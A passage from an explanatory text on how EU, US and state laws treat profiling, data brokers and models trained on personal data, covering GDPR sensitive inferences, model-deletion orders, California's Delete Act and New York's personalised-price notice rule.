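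Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. The case concerned publishing the name of an official's spouse, which can reveal sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a label such as "probable gambling disorder" would very likely count as health data. It is less clear how the rule applies to several hundred unlabelled numbers from which a buyer could infer the same disorder.

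The GDPR can also apply to a model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may be able to order the developer to delete it. Whether the GDPR applies to the model would rarely be an issue for a reward model trained on strangers' opinions of recipes, but it easily could be for a chatbot tuned to one customer's wishes.

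Regulators have imposed large fines for profiling. In October 2024 Ireland's data protection authority fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing users' behaviour to target advertising, partly because users' consent was neither properly informed nor freely given. In the UK, which now has its own version of the GDPR, the dispute over Sky Betting's marketing also shows how much can depend on what counts as consent.

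In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes that would make it easier to train AI on personal data and would narrow the definition of personal data for companies that can't identify the person concerned. The narrower definition could matter for firms that buy embeddings without names, since Beková and Alves showed that a buyer may be able to use a few known film ratings to re-identify people. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

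### American action against data brokers

American authorities have relied mainly on general laws against fraud and against unfair or deceptive business practices. The Epsilon prosecution was for conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. In 2021 KBM Group, another marketing company, agreed to pay $42 million in a similar settlement with the Justice Department. Such cases can be brought against people who knowingly help a fraud, but not against a broker who carelessly sells the same list.

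The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had used Facebook data to predict people's personalities for political targeting, required the firm to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. By then the firm had been bankrupt for more than a year, and nobody could be sure where all the copies were.

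More recently, the Commission accused the location-data broker Gravy Analytics of selling lists of people based on their visits to medical and religious places. The order it finalised in January 2025 required the company to delete its old location data and the products it had developed from them; deleting only the raw data would have left the lists intact.

California's Delete Act gives individuals a more direct remedy. A resident can send one deletion request to every data broker registered in the state, and since August 2026 brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and delete the person's data. They must also delete inferences about the person, but the law doesn't expressly require them to retrain models that learned from the deleted data. Nor does it cover data a company holds about its own customers, so a gambler couldn't use it to make his bookmaker delete his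 betting history.

The state's privacy agency has begun to enforce the registration rules. In January 2026 it announced a $45,000 fine against Datamasters, an unregistered broker that had sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction. The agency also ordered the company to stop selling Californians' data. The sales ban probably matters more than the fine, which was small for a business of this kind.

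### State laws on personalised prices

New York requires shops that use a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" beside the price. The law took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a retail group's argument that it violated free speech. Each violation can cost up to $1,000.

Priya learns from the notice that her headphones have a personalized price, and she can then look for another shop. She doesn't learn whether the price is higher than other people's or which data the shop used. The law also doesn't cover the steering in the Federal Trade Commission's thermometer example, because no price changes.

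California's law on pricing algorithms, in force since January 2026, deals mostly with competitors who use a shared algorithm to restrain trade. It doesn't cover a shop that builds its own model to estimate the most each customer will pay. Legislators in several states have proposed banning prices based on personal data. Such bans would restrict how companies use these estimates but wouldn't stop companies from making them.
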